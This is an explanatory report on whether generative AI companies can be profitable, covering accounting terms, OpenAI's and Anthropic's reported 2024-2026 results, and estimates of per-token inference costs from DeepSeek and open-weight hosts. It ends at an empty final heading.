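# Whether AI companies can profit from their models, and how their losses compare with those of earlier technology markets

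## How AI companies earn and spend money

Generative AI companies build models that write text, produce software code, answer questions and make images, and they charge people and businesses to use them. The largest specialists are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google, Meta and others build models inside much bigger businesses. Sales have grown at a pace with few precedents. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from the company's unaudited filing, that Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's costs still exceeded its revenue that quarter, OpenAI lost far more in 2025, and investors have covered the losses.

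Investors have financed years of losses before, in ride-hailing, online retail, railways and fibre-optic cable, with widely varying results. Whether AI does better or worse depends on a few costs and prices. Much of the public argument about these goes wrong because people use one word for two different numbers, so this section defines its terms first.

### What the companies sell

Models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words. Developers who build a model into their own product usually pay by the token. Their software sends requests to the model and receives answers through an API (application programming interface). At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a 1,000-word request with a 500-word answer uses about 2,000 tokens and costs the developer two cents. In practice, AI companies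 usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads.

API revenue depends on both usage and price, so price cuts can offset some of the revenue gained from higher usage. Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Total revenue still rose by 47%.

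Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so the company collects the same $20 whether a customer sends ten messages or, up to some limit, ten thousand. Large organisations sign their own contracts, which may charge per employee, per token or both, usually with a volume discount. The newest source of income is advertising to people who pay little or nothing to use a chatbot. Sacra, an investment research firm, put OpenAI's advertising business at $1 billion a year in August 2026, a small part of the company's sales, more than half of which came from businesses. Usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to the company's filing, as reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

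Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training produced) anyone can download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run such a model or sell access to it, and these sellers pay to run it but not to develop it.

### What the companies buy

AI companies spend the most on computing, which they need for two purposes. One is inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Inference costs rise with use, whereas an additional user of ordinary software costs the seller almost nothing. Even users who pay nothing therefore add to an AI company's costs. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026), by Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho of the research group Epoch AI, estimates that free users accounted for 40% to 50% of the computing OpenAI used for inference in 2025.

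Training and development cost is what a company spends on building a model before selling it. This includes the final training run, earlier experiments, failed attempts and researchers' pay. The cost is the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

AI companies also pay for staff, marketing, offices and lawyers. Staff costs are hard to classify, since the same engineers may keep today's service running and help build the next model. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that 40% of OpenAI's staff costs went on running models, to match the share of its computing used for that purpose, and called this a best guess.

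Companies report these costs under four headings. "Cost of revenue" covers the direct cost of serving customers, "research and development" covers training and experiments, and "sales and marketing" and "general and administrative" cover most of the rest. OpenAI's cost of revenue rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025. The technology news site TechSpot interpreted the rise as a sign of growing inference costs, which is reasonable, although cost of revenue can include other expenses.

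### One invented company, one year

Suppose a company has revenue of 100, in any currency. It spends 45 on inference for paying customers, 15 on inference for free users, 80 on development and 20 on everything else. Its costs total 160, so it loses 60. The company can present that year in its accounts in two ways, depending on where it records the cost of inference for free users.

| | Free users under marketing | Free users under cost of revenue |
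|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of revenue | 45 | 60 |
| **Gross margin** | **55%** | **40%** |
| Development | 80 | 80 |
| Marketing and other costs | 35 | 20 |
| **Operating loss** | **60** | **60** |
| Non-cash charge | 100 | 100 |
| **Net loss** | **160** | **160** |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. It shows how much each sale contributes towards other costs and profit, and investors compare it with the 60% to 80% typical of software companies. The invented company can change its gross margin by 15 points, without changing its operations, by choosing whether to count the computing used by free users as a direct cost. Leaving it out gives the higher figure, which can be defended on the grounds that the company could end free access without affecting paying customers, much as a shop could stop handing out samples. That argument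 weakens once free users see advertisements, because the computing they use is then a direct cost of earning advertising revenue.

The same problem arises in real accounts. Press reports put OpenAI's sales and marketing costs at about $300 million for 2024 and $2 billion for the first half of 2025. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that the later figure probably included inference for free users and the earlier one did not. Leaked audited accounts, published in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, put the 2024 costs at $1.11 billion, nearly four times the press figure. The higher figure fits their explanation, though share-based pay or another item could also explain part of the gap.

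Gross margin also depends on how a company counts sales made through partners. Anthropic sells some of its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and lists the partner's share as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Accounting rules also permit a company to count only what it keeps. Suppose partners take 6 of the invented company's 100 in revenue, and the company includes that 6 in its other costs. If it counted only what it keeps, revenue would fall to 94 and other costs to 14, so the gross margin would drop from 55% to 52%. The operating loss would still be 60.

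Operating profit or loss is revenue minus all running costs, including research, staff and marketing. It stays the same if a company moves a cost from one heading to another, so it is safer for comparing two companies. An in-between measure leaves out development costs and covers only the running of existing models. By that measure the invented company makes a profit of 20, and the argument over AI profits is largely about whether it is reasonable to leave out the 80 it spends on development.

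Net loss is the final accounting result, and it can include large charges that involve no cash. Suppose investors had earlier lent the company 50 through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The company's prospects improve, the notes triple in value to 150, and accounting rules make the company record the increase as a loss. Its net loss rises by 100 to 160, although it has paid out no cash. Sevilla and colleagues left such charges out of their estimates because, they argue, the charges affect how investors divide the profits and not what the products earn. This is why OpenAI's 2025 loss was reported from the same leaked accounts as both about $21 billion, which is roughly spending minus revenue, and $38.5 billion, which is the net loss.

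The cash a company uses up can also differ from its operating loss. If the invented company pays 15 of its costs in shares, mostly to staff, it loses 60 but uses up only about 45 of cash. Existing owners bear the other 15 because their share of the company shrinks. Many companies also publish an "adjusted" operating result that leaves out share-based pay. Here that would also be a loss of 45, but the two figures match only because the example is simple. In practice, a customer who pays for a year in advance brings in cash before the company has earned the revenue, and a company that buys its own chips pays at once but spreads the cost over several years of accounts. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic filed an operating loss of $693 million, an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, a net loss of $80.7 billion and a positive cash flow from operations of $3.93 billion.

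### Numbers about the future

Run-rate revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year. If the invented company had revenue of 12 in December, its run rate is 12 × 12 = 144, even though its revenue for the whole year was 100. Both figures are correct, and steady growth is enough to produce the gap. A company that starts with revenue of about 5.4 in January and grows by 7.5% a month will end up with almost exactly these numbers. The two figures are the same for a company that has stopped growing, so the gap between them is a rough measure of how fast a company is growing.

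Comparing one company's run rate with another's yearly revenue is misleading, as is dividing a year's losses by a run rate. Anthropic reported a run rate of $81 billion in November 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*), but its revenue over the first nine months of that year was about $33 billion. The run rate is also not a standard accounting measure. Most companies annualise recent revenue, but some annualise recent bookings, which are signed orders for which they have not yet earned the revenue (Augment, *Anthropic's S-1*).

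The reliability of a financial figure depends on its source. An audited figure is one that an outside accounting firm has checked. A filed figure is one the company has given to a regulator, and the company is legally liable if it is misleading, but companies often file quarterly figures before any audit. Leaked documents may be genuine but lack the notes that explain them. Press reports rely on people whose interests the reader doesn't know, and the accuracy of outside estimates depends on their assumptions.

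A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity in future years, and the company often has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Suppose the invented company commits to 60 a year for five years, starting next January, which matches its inference spending this year. The commitment totals 300 but adds nothing to this year's operating loss. If half the paying customers then leave, the annual cost of serving paying customers falls from 45 to about 22, but the company still owes 60 a year.

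AI companies sign long-term computing contracts because capacity bought at short notice costs more. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of short-term computing and a large non-cash charge for donations. By then, its commitments for later years had reached about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 70% of the value of the contracts listed in the company's first filing was non-cancellable. But much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment.

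### Three things people call a subsidy

In the AI industry, a subsidy is investors' money that lets a company charge customers less than some cost. Whether a price is subsidized depends on which cost it is compared with. This is clearest in unit economics, the revenue and cost of one unit sold, such as one subscriber or a million tokens.

A company can charge a customer less than it spends to serve them. It loses $30 a month on a subscriber who pays $20 and uses $50 of inference. Lighter users may cover that loss without any investor's money. If they don't, growth increases the company's losses. If serving the invented company's paying customers had cost 110 instead of 45, every further 100 of sales would have added 10 to its loss.

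Some prices cover the cost of serving a model but not the cost of developing it. The invented company's customers pay 100 for a service that costs 45 to run, and the remaining 55 doesn't cover its other 115 of costs. Growth can help in this case. If free use, development and other costs stay the same, the company breaks even at revenue of about 209. If free use grows in step with paid use, it needs 250. But if development spending also grows in step with revenue, the company loses money at any size. At revenue of 250, it would spend 200 on development and lose 120. Sevilla and colleagues raise this possibility as a reason an investor might doubt that fast-growing revenue will turn into profit.

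Free users pay nothing, but Sevilla and colleagues describe free access as OpenAI's main way of advertising its products. The invented company spends 15 on free users and keeps 55 of every 100 in revenue from paying users. To cover its cost, the free service must therefore bring in about 27 of paid revenue that the company would not otherwise have earned. Outsiders can rarely tell whether it does, because the accounts include the number of people who started paying but not the number who would have paid anyway.

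## What the accounts of AI companies show

OpenAI is a private company and publishes no accounts, so outsiders depend on leaks. In June 2026 Ed Zitron's newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025, which the *Financial Times* independently verified. The only figures for 2026 come from press reports of what OpenAI told its investors.

Anthropic's figures have stronger legal backing because they come from a prospectus, the document a company must publish in the United States before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it in October 2026 and added its third-quarter results on November 2. The 2026 results are unaudited. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, had listed their shares earlier in the year, but the research firm SemiAnalysis noted that Anthropic would be the first AI lab of its scale to do so.

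The table gives the main results in billions of dollars. An adjusted result leaves out share-based pay and, at Anthropic, non-cash charitable donations.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating result | Net loss | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.70 | −8.78 | – | 5.09 | Audited, leaked |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.07 | −20.92 | – | 38.53 | Audited, leaked |
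| OpenAI, Q1 2026 | 5.7 | −9.3 | – | 21.3 | Press report |
| OpenAI, Q2 2026 | 6.7 | – | −10.1 | – | Press report |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | 10.0 | −13.5 | −10.9 | – | Press report |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.59 | – | – | – | Filed |
| Anthropic, Q1 2026 | 4.73 | −1.67 | about −0.6 | – | Filed, unaudited |
| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | 11.56 | +0.97 | about +2.2 | – | Filed, unaudited |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | 16.96 | −0.57 | about +2.5 | 23.29 | Filed, unaudited |
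| Anthropic, Jan–Sep 2026 | 33.24 | −1.26 | about +4.2 | 104.04 | Filed, unaudited |

A few entries are calculations. OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss is its adjusted loss plus share-based pay. Anthropic's first-quarter operating loss is its first-half loss plus its second-quarter profit, and its adjusted quarterly results are its revenue multiplied by the margins it reported.

### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

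OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, down from $3.37 in 2024. Research and development alone cost $19.18 billion, more than the company's revenue. That cost grew about 2.5-fold in the year while revenue grew 3.5-fold, which is the main reason the loss shrank relative to revenue even though it more than doubled in dollars.

Even with no research and development spending, OpenAI would have lost about $1.0 billion in 2024 and $1.7 billion in 2025, because the cost of revenue, marketing and administration together exceeded revenue. Its accounts therefore don't support the common defence of such losses, that existing models make money and building the next ones causes the loss. The shortfall fell from 26% of revenue to 13%, and OpenAI could have closed it in 2025 by spending less on sales and marketing, which rose fivefold that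 year to $5.73 billion.

Half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft. OpenAI paid it $10.59 billion under research and development, $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, and smaller sums under other categories. As capefearadvisors points out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Microsoft is both OpenAI's largest supplier of computing and one of its investors, and it received about 81% of the cost of revenue. OpenAI's margins therefore depend on prices it negotiated with a part-owner. Microsoft and SoftBank, another investor, also paid OpenAI a combined $1.17 billion in 2025, about 9% of its revenue.

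The same accounts show a loss of about $8 billion, $21 billion, $38.5 billion or $60 billion, depending on which items are included. The operating loss was $20.92 billion. OpenAI also recorded a loss of $41.55 billion on convertible interests and warrants, which are rights that can turn into ownership. Investors held these rights instead of ordinary shares until OpenAI restructured in late 2025. US accounting rules treated them as a debt that grew whenever OpenAI's valuation rose. After interest and smaller items, the net loss was $60.35 billion.

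OpenAI assigned $21.82 billion of that loss to other owners within the group, which left $38.53 billion for OpenAI itself. Companies normally split a loss this way when outsiders own part of a subsidiary, but Zitron found OpenAI's use of the method in 2024 unclear.

The lowest figure comes from the *Financial Times*, as reported in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). It leaves out the revaluation, share-based pay, computing credits from Microsoft and other non-cash items. Leaving out the revaluation is reasonable, because it has nothing to do with selling or building AI. Leaving out the credits is less reasonable, because they covered computing that OpenAI used, and once they run out it must buy the same computing with cash.

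Non-cash costs probably also explain why OpenAI's losses looked smaller before the leak. In November 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected to spend about $22 billion that year against $13 billion in sales, or $1.69 for each dollar of sales. The sales forecast was accurate, but audited spending was $12 billion higher than forecast. That difference is close to the $13 billion gap between the operating loss and the *Financial Times* figure.

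### OpenAI's gross margin and its free users

OpenAI's gross margin was 43% in 2025, up from 28% in 2024, according to its audited figures. Documents that OpenAI shared with its shareholders show a lower margin of 39% for the first quarter of 2026, up from 33%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*.

The margin rose on the shareholders' measure, so comparing the 43% with the 39% would wrongly suggest that it fell. The two measures probably count different costs. If the 33% refers to 2025, the shareholders' measure includes about $1.3 billion of costs that the audited accounts record under another heading. The most likely candidate is computing for free users, since companies can choose where to record it, but no leaked document confirms this.

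The payments to Microsoft allow a rough check on whether OpenAI recorded free users' computing as marketing, as Sevilla and colleagues thought likely. They estimated that free users took 40% to 50% of inference computing. If OpenAI recorded that computing as marketing and bought all its inference from Microsoft, Microsoft would have received between $4 billion and $6 billion under sales and marketing. It received $527 million. Either OpenAI kept most of the free users' computing in cost of revenue, or it bought that computing from other suppliers, or free users took a smaller share than estimated. Some of the $6.05 billion may also be Microsoft's contractual share of OpenAI's revenue, which would make the check less precise.

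The meaning of the 43% margin depends on whether the $7.5 billion cost of revenue includes computing for free users. If it does, the margin on paying customers alone is higher than 43%. At the other extreme, if the entire marketing budget went on computing for free users, a margin that included them would be slightly below zero.

### OpenAI's losses in 2026

Reports of OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss differ by $2.6 billion because the lower figure, $10.9 billion, is adjusted to leave out share-based pay. This explanation comes from 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial site's account of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Adding that pay back gives $13.5 billion. Some coverage, such as Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026), gave the $10.9 billion without saying it was adjusted, which makes the loss look about a fifth smaller than it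 was.

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports from the same documents that, on the adjusted measure, OpenAI lost $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. With share-based pay included, the third-quarter loss was $1.35 per dollar. The first quarter's $9.3 billion loss probably includes share-based pay, because The Decoder gives it as a plain operating loss. If so, the loss grew by 45% from the first quarter to the third while revenue grew by 75%, which means OpenAI lost more in total but less per dollar of revenue.

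The revaluation charges also continued after 2025. Revaluing investors' rights accounted for $12.4 billion of the first-quarter net loss, although a person familiar with the accounts had told the *Financial Times* that the company did not expect the 2025 charge to recur.

OpenAI used $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter, only 40% of its operating loss. Its cash use seems to have caught up with its losses since then. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a projection that the company will use $45 billion in 2026, more than it had expected. If both figures use the same definition, the projection implies that it will use about $41 billion from the second quarter through the fourth, an average of nearly $14 billion a quarter. That is more than its adjusted operating loss in either the second or the third quarter.

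A source familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If that is all cash or easily sold securities, the money would last just under three years at the 2026 pace. Raising more has become harder. OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round even after cutting both its target valuation and the amount it wanted.

Investors' doubts are mainly about revenue growth. OpenAI told investors that its run-rate revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September. Landymore reports that this was $20 billion less than the company had told them a month before. Run-rate revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below the company's internal expectations.

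OpenAI's quarterly sales can rise even if its run rate stays flat. A rate of $50 billion a year is $12.5 billion a quarter, 25% more than its third-quarter revenue, because it reached that rate only towards the end of the quarter. If the rate holds through December, revenue for 2026 will be about $35 billion, some $10 billion less than the cash OpenAI expects to use. These estimates depend on the run rate, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates that figure. Some companies extrapolate from a quarter and others from a single day.

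### Anthropic's profit and loss

Anthropic earned more in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. Rijo reports that the prospectus attributes the loss to the $5.0 billion of short-term computing and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter. The cost of short-term computing is harder to exclude, because it was about half of all the computing Anthropic paid for in the quarter and customers were using at least some of it. Only the extra price is avoidable, and Anthropic describes that price only as "significantly more" than it pays under multi-year contracts. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects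 to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity.

The cost of that computing is clearer in the adjusted margin, which leaves out both donations and share-based pay and fell from 19% to 15%. Excluding donations alone hides the fall, because share-based pay stayed at roughly $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter while revenue grew by 47%, which offset the higher cost of computing. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts computing and infrastructure expense at $9.86 billion in the third quarter, about $4.3 billion more than in the second. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, so Anthropic spent about 80 cents of each extra dollar on computing.

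### A $104 billion loss with cash coming in

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic recorded a net loss of $104.0 billion, although its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash. Changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for $94.3 billion of the loss and did not use cash.

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. This made the noteholders' right to its shares far more valuable, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss, although it paid out no cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which discusses the first version of the prospectus, argues that the notes have in effect already become shares. The charge does reflect a real cost to the earlier shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company than they would if the noteholders had paid the later price.

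Press coverage did not always separate operating losses from net losses. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) led with the net loss, while the headline of Deutscher (2026) was *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*. The operating result did worsen in the third quarter, but the net loss of $23.3 billion was well below the average of about $40 billion for the first two quarters.

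Removing the revaluation leaves a loss of $9.7 billion. Of this, $1.26 billion is the operating loss, and Sacra does not itemise the other $8.5 billion or so, which falls below the operating line. Share-based pay and donation charges used no cash, and adding them back to the operating loss gives the adjusted profit of about $4.2 billion. The remaining $2.4 billion of the $6.6 billion in incoming cash could reflect interest on Anthropic's cash, advance payments from customers, unpaid bills, or depreciation of equipment it had already bought.

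Operating cash flow leaves out purchases of new equipment, so it can be positive even if Anthropic can't pay for its own expansion. Free cash flow, which subtracts those purchases, is a stricter test. Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not yet generated any free cash flow and had "deployed" $126.8 billion of capital. The second claim is misleading if "deployed" means the money is gone. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it has used up about $10 billion since it began. His conclusion that Anthropic "is profitable" holds only for the cash and adjusted measures. By the ordinary operating measure, it lost money over the nine months.

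The result is still better than the company had planned. According to the documents Fortune described in November 2025, Anthropic expected to burn cash equal to about a third of its revenue in 2026 and to break even in 2028. OpenAI expected its 2028 operating losses to equal about three-quarters of that year's revenue.

### Comparing the two companies

OpenAI's leaked accounts separate the cost of revenue from research and development, so outsiders can calculate its gross margin. Anthropic reports one combined expense for computing and infrastructure, and gives its revenue as a multiple of that expense. The multiple was 2.08 in the second quarter and 1.72 in the third.

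Revenue of 1.72 times computing costs leaves Anthropic with 42% of its revenue after computing. This is close to OpenAI's 43% only by coincidence, because Anthropic's figure is after all its computing, including any used for training, while OpenAI's is before the cost of training new models. Anthropic's gross margin is therefore probably well above 42%. It would be below 42% only if its other direct costs, such as customer support, exceeded its computing costs for training and research.

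Comparing OpenAI's revenue with its total spending on computing is fairer. Its payments to Microsoft give a rough total for 2025, though they leave out other suppliers and may include some non-computing charges. On that basis, OpenAI had about 76 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. Anthropic had less revenue per dollar, at 58 cents in the first nine months of 2025.

The first-half expense in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) implies a multiple of about 1.4 for Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. In less than a year, the company went from earning well under its computing bill to earning twice that bill, and then lost part of the gain in one quarter. A ratio that moves this fast is a poor basis for a long-range forecast in either direction.

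Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts the full price of sales through its cloud partners, while Dina notes that OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This raises Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, but it cannot explain the whole difference between Anthropic's $17.0 billion and OpenAI's $10.0 billion in the third quarter. Partners would have to keep 41% of all Anthropic's revenue for the two to be equal.

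The gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's operating results is much larger than any of these accounting differences. In the third quarter, Anthropic's operating loss was 3% of its revenue, while OpenAI's, including share-based pay, was 135%. Neither company is a reliable guide to the industry as a whole.

### What the accounts leave out

Neither company's figures show whether any particular model made money. Zitron thinks the $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft under research and development most likely went on training, but the accounts don't divide that sum between models, or between final training runs and failed experiments. A year's accounts also combine revenue from models the company finished earlier with the cost of models it has not yet released. When revenue is growing several-fold a year, that mismatch makes a company look less profitable than its individual models might be.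 It also makes the claim that each model earns back its cost hard to disprove.

The accounts also do not show which customers are profitable. Anthropic reports revenue from usage fees and subscriptions separately, but not how much computing each group of customers uses, so a profit on developers could hide a loss on heavy subscribers, or the reverse.

Some of Anthropic's revenue may not last. The company estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, more than its operating loss for the period. Strict enforcement would remove that revenue but also free some computing capacity.

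Results for past quarters also leave out most of what a company has promised to spend, such as Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments. Google, which sells competing models, has no equivalent of either company's accounts because it develops Gemini inside a much larger and very profitable business.

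## Whether the price of using a model covers the cost of running it

The accounts don't show whether the price developers pay per token covers the cost of producing it. Outsiders can estimate that cost from the hourly cost of the hardware, the number of tokens it can produce in an hour, and the share of the time it is busy. Chip rental prices are public, and anyone with an open-weight model can measure its speed, but sellers rarely disclose how busy their machines are.

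### What a million tokens costs to produce

The calculation is a pair of divisions:

cost per token = hourly cost of hardware ÷ tokens per hour at full load ÷ share of time busy

Suppose a server costs $24 an hour and produces 5,000 tokens a second, or 18 million an hour. If it is always busy, a million tokens cost $24 ÷ 18, or $1.33. If it is busy half the time, it averages 9 million tokens an hour and the cost per million doubles to $2.67. If it is busy a tenth of the time, the cost per million is $13.33.

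Engineers often leave idle time out of their cost estimates. *The Inference Engineering Pareto Atlas* (2026), which compares techniques for serving models, calculates cost from only the hourly chip price and the measured output. This works for a test that keeps the chips constantly busy, but a seller also pays for them when demand is low. Some sellers use prices to shift work into those hours. Anthropic offers a discount on batch jobs that don't need an immediate answer, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Chinese developers have introduced peak and off-peak token prices.

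Output per hour depends most on batching, which means processing many requests together. To produce a token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory and then do arithmetic with them, and one reading can serve every request in the batch. Erdil (2025) calculates how much this helps in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper from Epoch AI. For example, a chip might need 20 milliseconds to read the parameters and 0.1 milliseconds of arithmetic per request, and be able to do both at once. A single request then occupies the chip for 20 milliseconds per token. Ten requests share that time, so each token uses 2 milliseconds. With 200 requests, the arithmetic also takes 20 milliseconds, and each token uses only 0.1 milliseconds of chip time. A larger batch makes every customer wait longer without reducing the chip time per token.

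In Erdil's notation, the best batch size is *b\** = *pC* ÷ 2*B*, where *p* is the number of bytes per parameter, *C* is the chip's arithmetic speed and *B* is its memory speed. The model's size cancels out, at least in the simplest case of one chip and short inputs.

Real savings are smaller than the 200-fold gap in the example because few sellers run a chip for one customer at a time. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost per token 2.6-fold, but notes that the machine was already partly full at the start. Large batches also slow replies. When several chips share the work on a model, they must exchange results, which takes longer as the batch grows, so a seller that promises fast replies has to use smaller batches and pay more per token.

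A model's memory reads and arithmetic both grow in proportion to its number of parameters, so a model half the size costs roughly half as much to run. Many recent models, known as mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic without making the whole model smaller.

Longer inputs raise the cost of every token that follows. To write each token, a model uses stored results for all the earlier text, and this store grows with the length of the input and the number of requests. Long inputs therefore add arithmetic and take up more of the chip's memory, which forces smaller batches. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, designed its models to compress the store, though using the stored results then takes about four times as much arithmetic.

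A seller can also save money by keeping the same stored results and reusing them when a customer sends the same text again, such as a long document or a set of instructions. This is called caching, and it lets the seller skip most of the work. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens of new input to its R1 model and $0.14 for repeated input, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*. It charged $2.19 for output, which costs more to produce because a model can read many tokens at once but writes them one after another.

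### What independent hosts charge

The prices charged by hosts of open-weight models offer a way to check running costs without relying on the developers. These hosts have no development costs to recover and usually pay no licence fee, according to a study by the research firm Rhodium described in 虎嗅's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). Any other host can sell the identical product, so nobody can charge much above cost for long. A price that several hosts sustain is therefore a rough upper limit on what the model costs to run.

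In 2024 a host called Fireworks sold Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, at 20 cents per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at 90 cents. Erdil compared such prices with the cost of renting chips at $2 an hour, and hosts appeared to charge less than twice that cost. That left less than half the price to cover staff, idle hours and any profit. The hosts were probably not making much money, but they weren't selling below the cost of computing.

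张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* summarises a more recent case from an Epoch AI study of how Chinese developers make money. In August 2026 Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and put the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between sellers, at half its normal price. A day later 12 other hosts were selling it. By September 15 there were 26, and eight of them charged less than Zhipu's promotional price. Zhipu's share of the model's tokens on the marketplace fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days.

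Eight separate businesses probably wouldn't all choose to lose money on someone else's model. One or two might do it for a few weeks to attract customers, and some may run a compressed version that is cheaper to serve. Their prices are good evidence, though not proof, that running GLM 5.3 Flash costs less than half of what Zhipu normally charges for it.

Developers' own margins on API sales vary much more. The same study gives Zhipu's gross margin on its API as 18.9% in 2025 and 24.6% in the first half of 2026, and estimates DeepSeek's at 70% to 80% on its V4 models. It attributes DeepSeek's lead mainly to efficient serving and to its use of more than 70% of its computing for training. A company that also trains models can switch machines to training when demand drops, while a host that only sells tokens has to pay for idle machines.

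### DeepSeek's theoretical margin

On March 1, 2025, DeepSeek published figures for one day of running its V3 and R1 models. It used an average of about 227 servers with eight chips each, which would cost $87,072 for the day at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. If it had billed every token at R1's prices, its revenue would have been $562,027. DeepSeek reported a theoretical "cost-profit margin" of 545%, which is profit divided by cost. Investors usually divide profit by revenue, which gives a margin of 85%.

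DeepSeek also gave token counts, so outsiders can check the calculation. Customers sent 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion were repeated text from the cache, and received 168 billion output tokens. At the R1 prices above, that comes to $562,000. DeepSeek's figures for the speed of each server imply that input cost it about $0.06 per million tokens on average and output about $0.30, which is about a seventh of the price it charged for output.

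Actual revenue was much lower because, according to DeepSeek, V3 was far cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and it gave discounts at night. The News' *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* includes the company's warning about lower revenue, but DeepSeek did not say how much it collected. To cover its computing costs, it needed to collect about 15% of the theoretical sum, or 31% if chips had cost $4 an hour.

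This is still DeepSeek's account of its own business, and it omits the costs of staff, training and any idle machines. It deserves more trust than most such accounts because DeepSeek released the models and explained its methods. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* describes the main method, which is to spread a model over many machines so that each can work on larger batches. Other engineers can test whether this method gives them similar speeds.

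### From open models to Claude and ChatGPT

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their main models, so hosts' prices can't be used directly to estimate what those models cost to run. Both companies charge much more than the hosts do. Rhodium found that a standard task costs $0.04 to $0.50 on leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 on the most expensive version of Claude. The gap could come from higher costs, higher margins or both.

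Anthropic's prices probably cover the cost of generating its models' output, judging by a comparison with DeepSeek. According to Sacra, Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5 and $20 for Opus 5.5. It would lose money on Sonnet's output only if Sonnet cost more than 33 times as much to run as DeepSeek's models did in early 2025, and on Opus's only if Opus cost more than 67 times as much. A loss is still possible, because a very large model handling long inputs in small batches might cost tens of times as much to run as DeepSeek's models did.

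Anthropic's filing is stronger evidence. In the first nine months of 2026, its usage-based sales brought in $26.3 billion, $7.5 billion more than the $18.8 billion it spent on all computing and infrastructure, including training and the computing that subscribers used. Cloud partners keep part of that revenue, but they would have to take more than a quarter of it to close the gap. The figures are unaudited, and they are totals, so Anthropic may still lose money on some customers with large discounts. But it is very unlikely that Anthropic sells API use as a whole below the cost of running its models.

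### The sceptics' case

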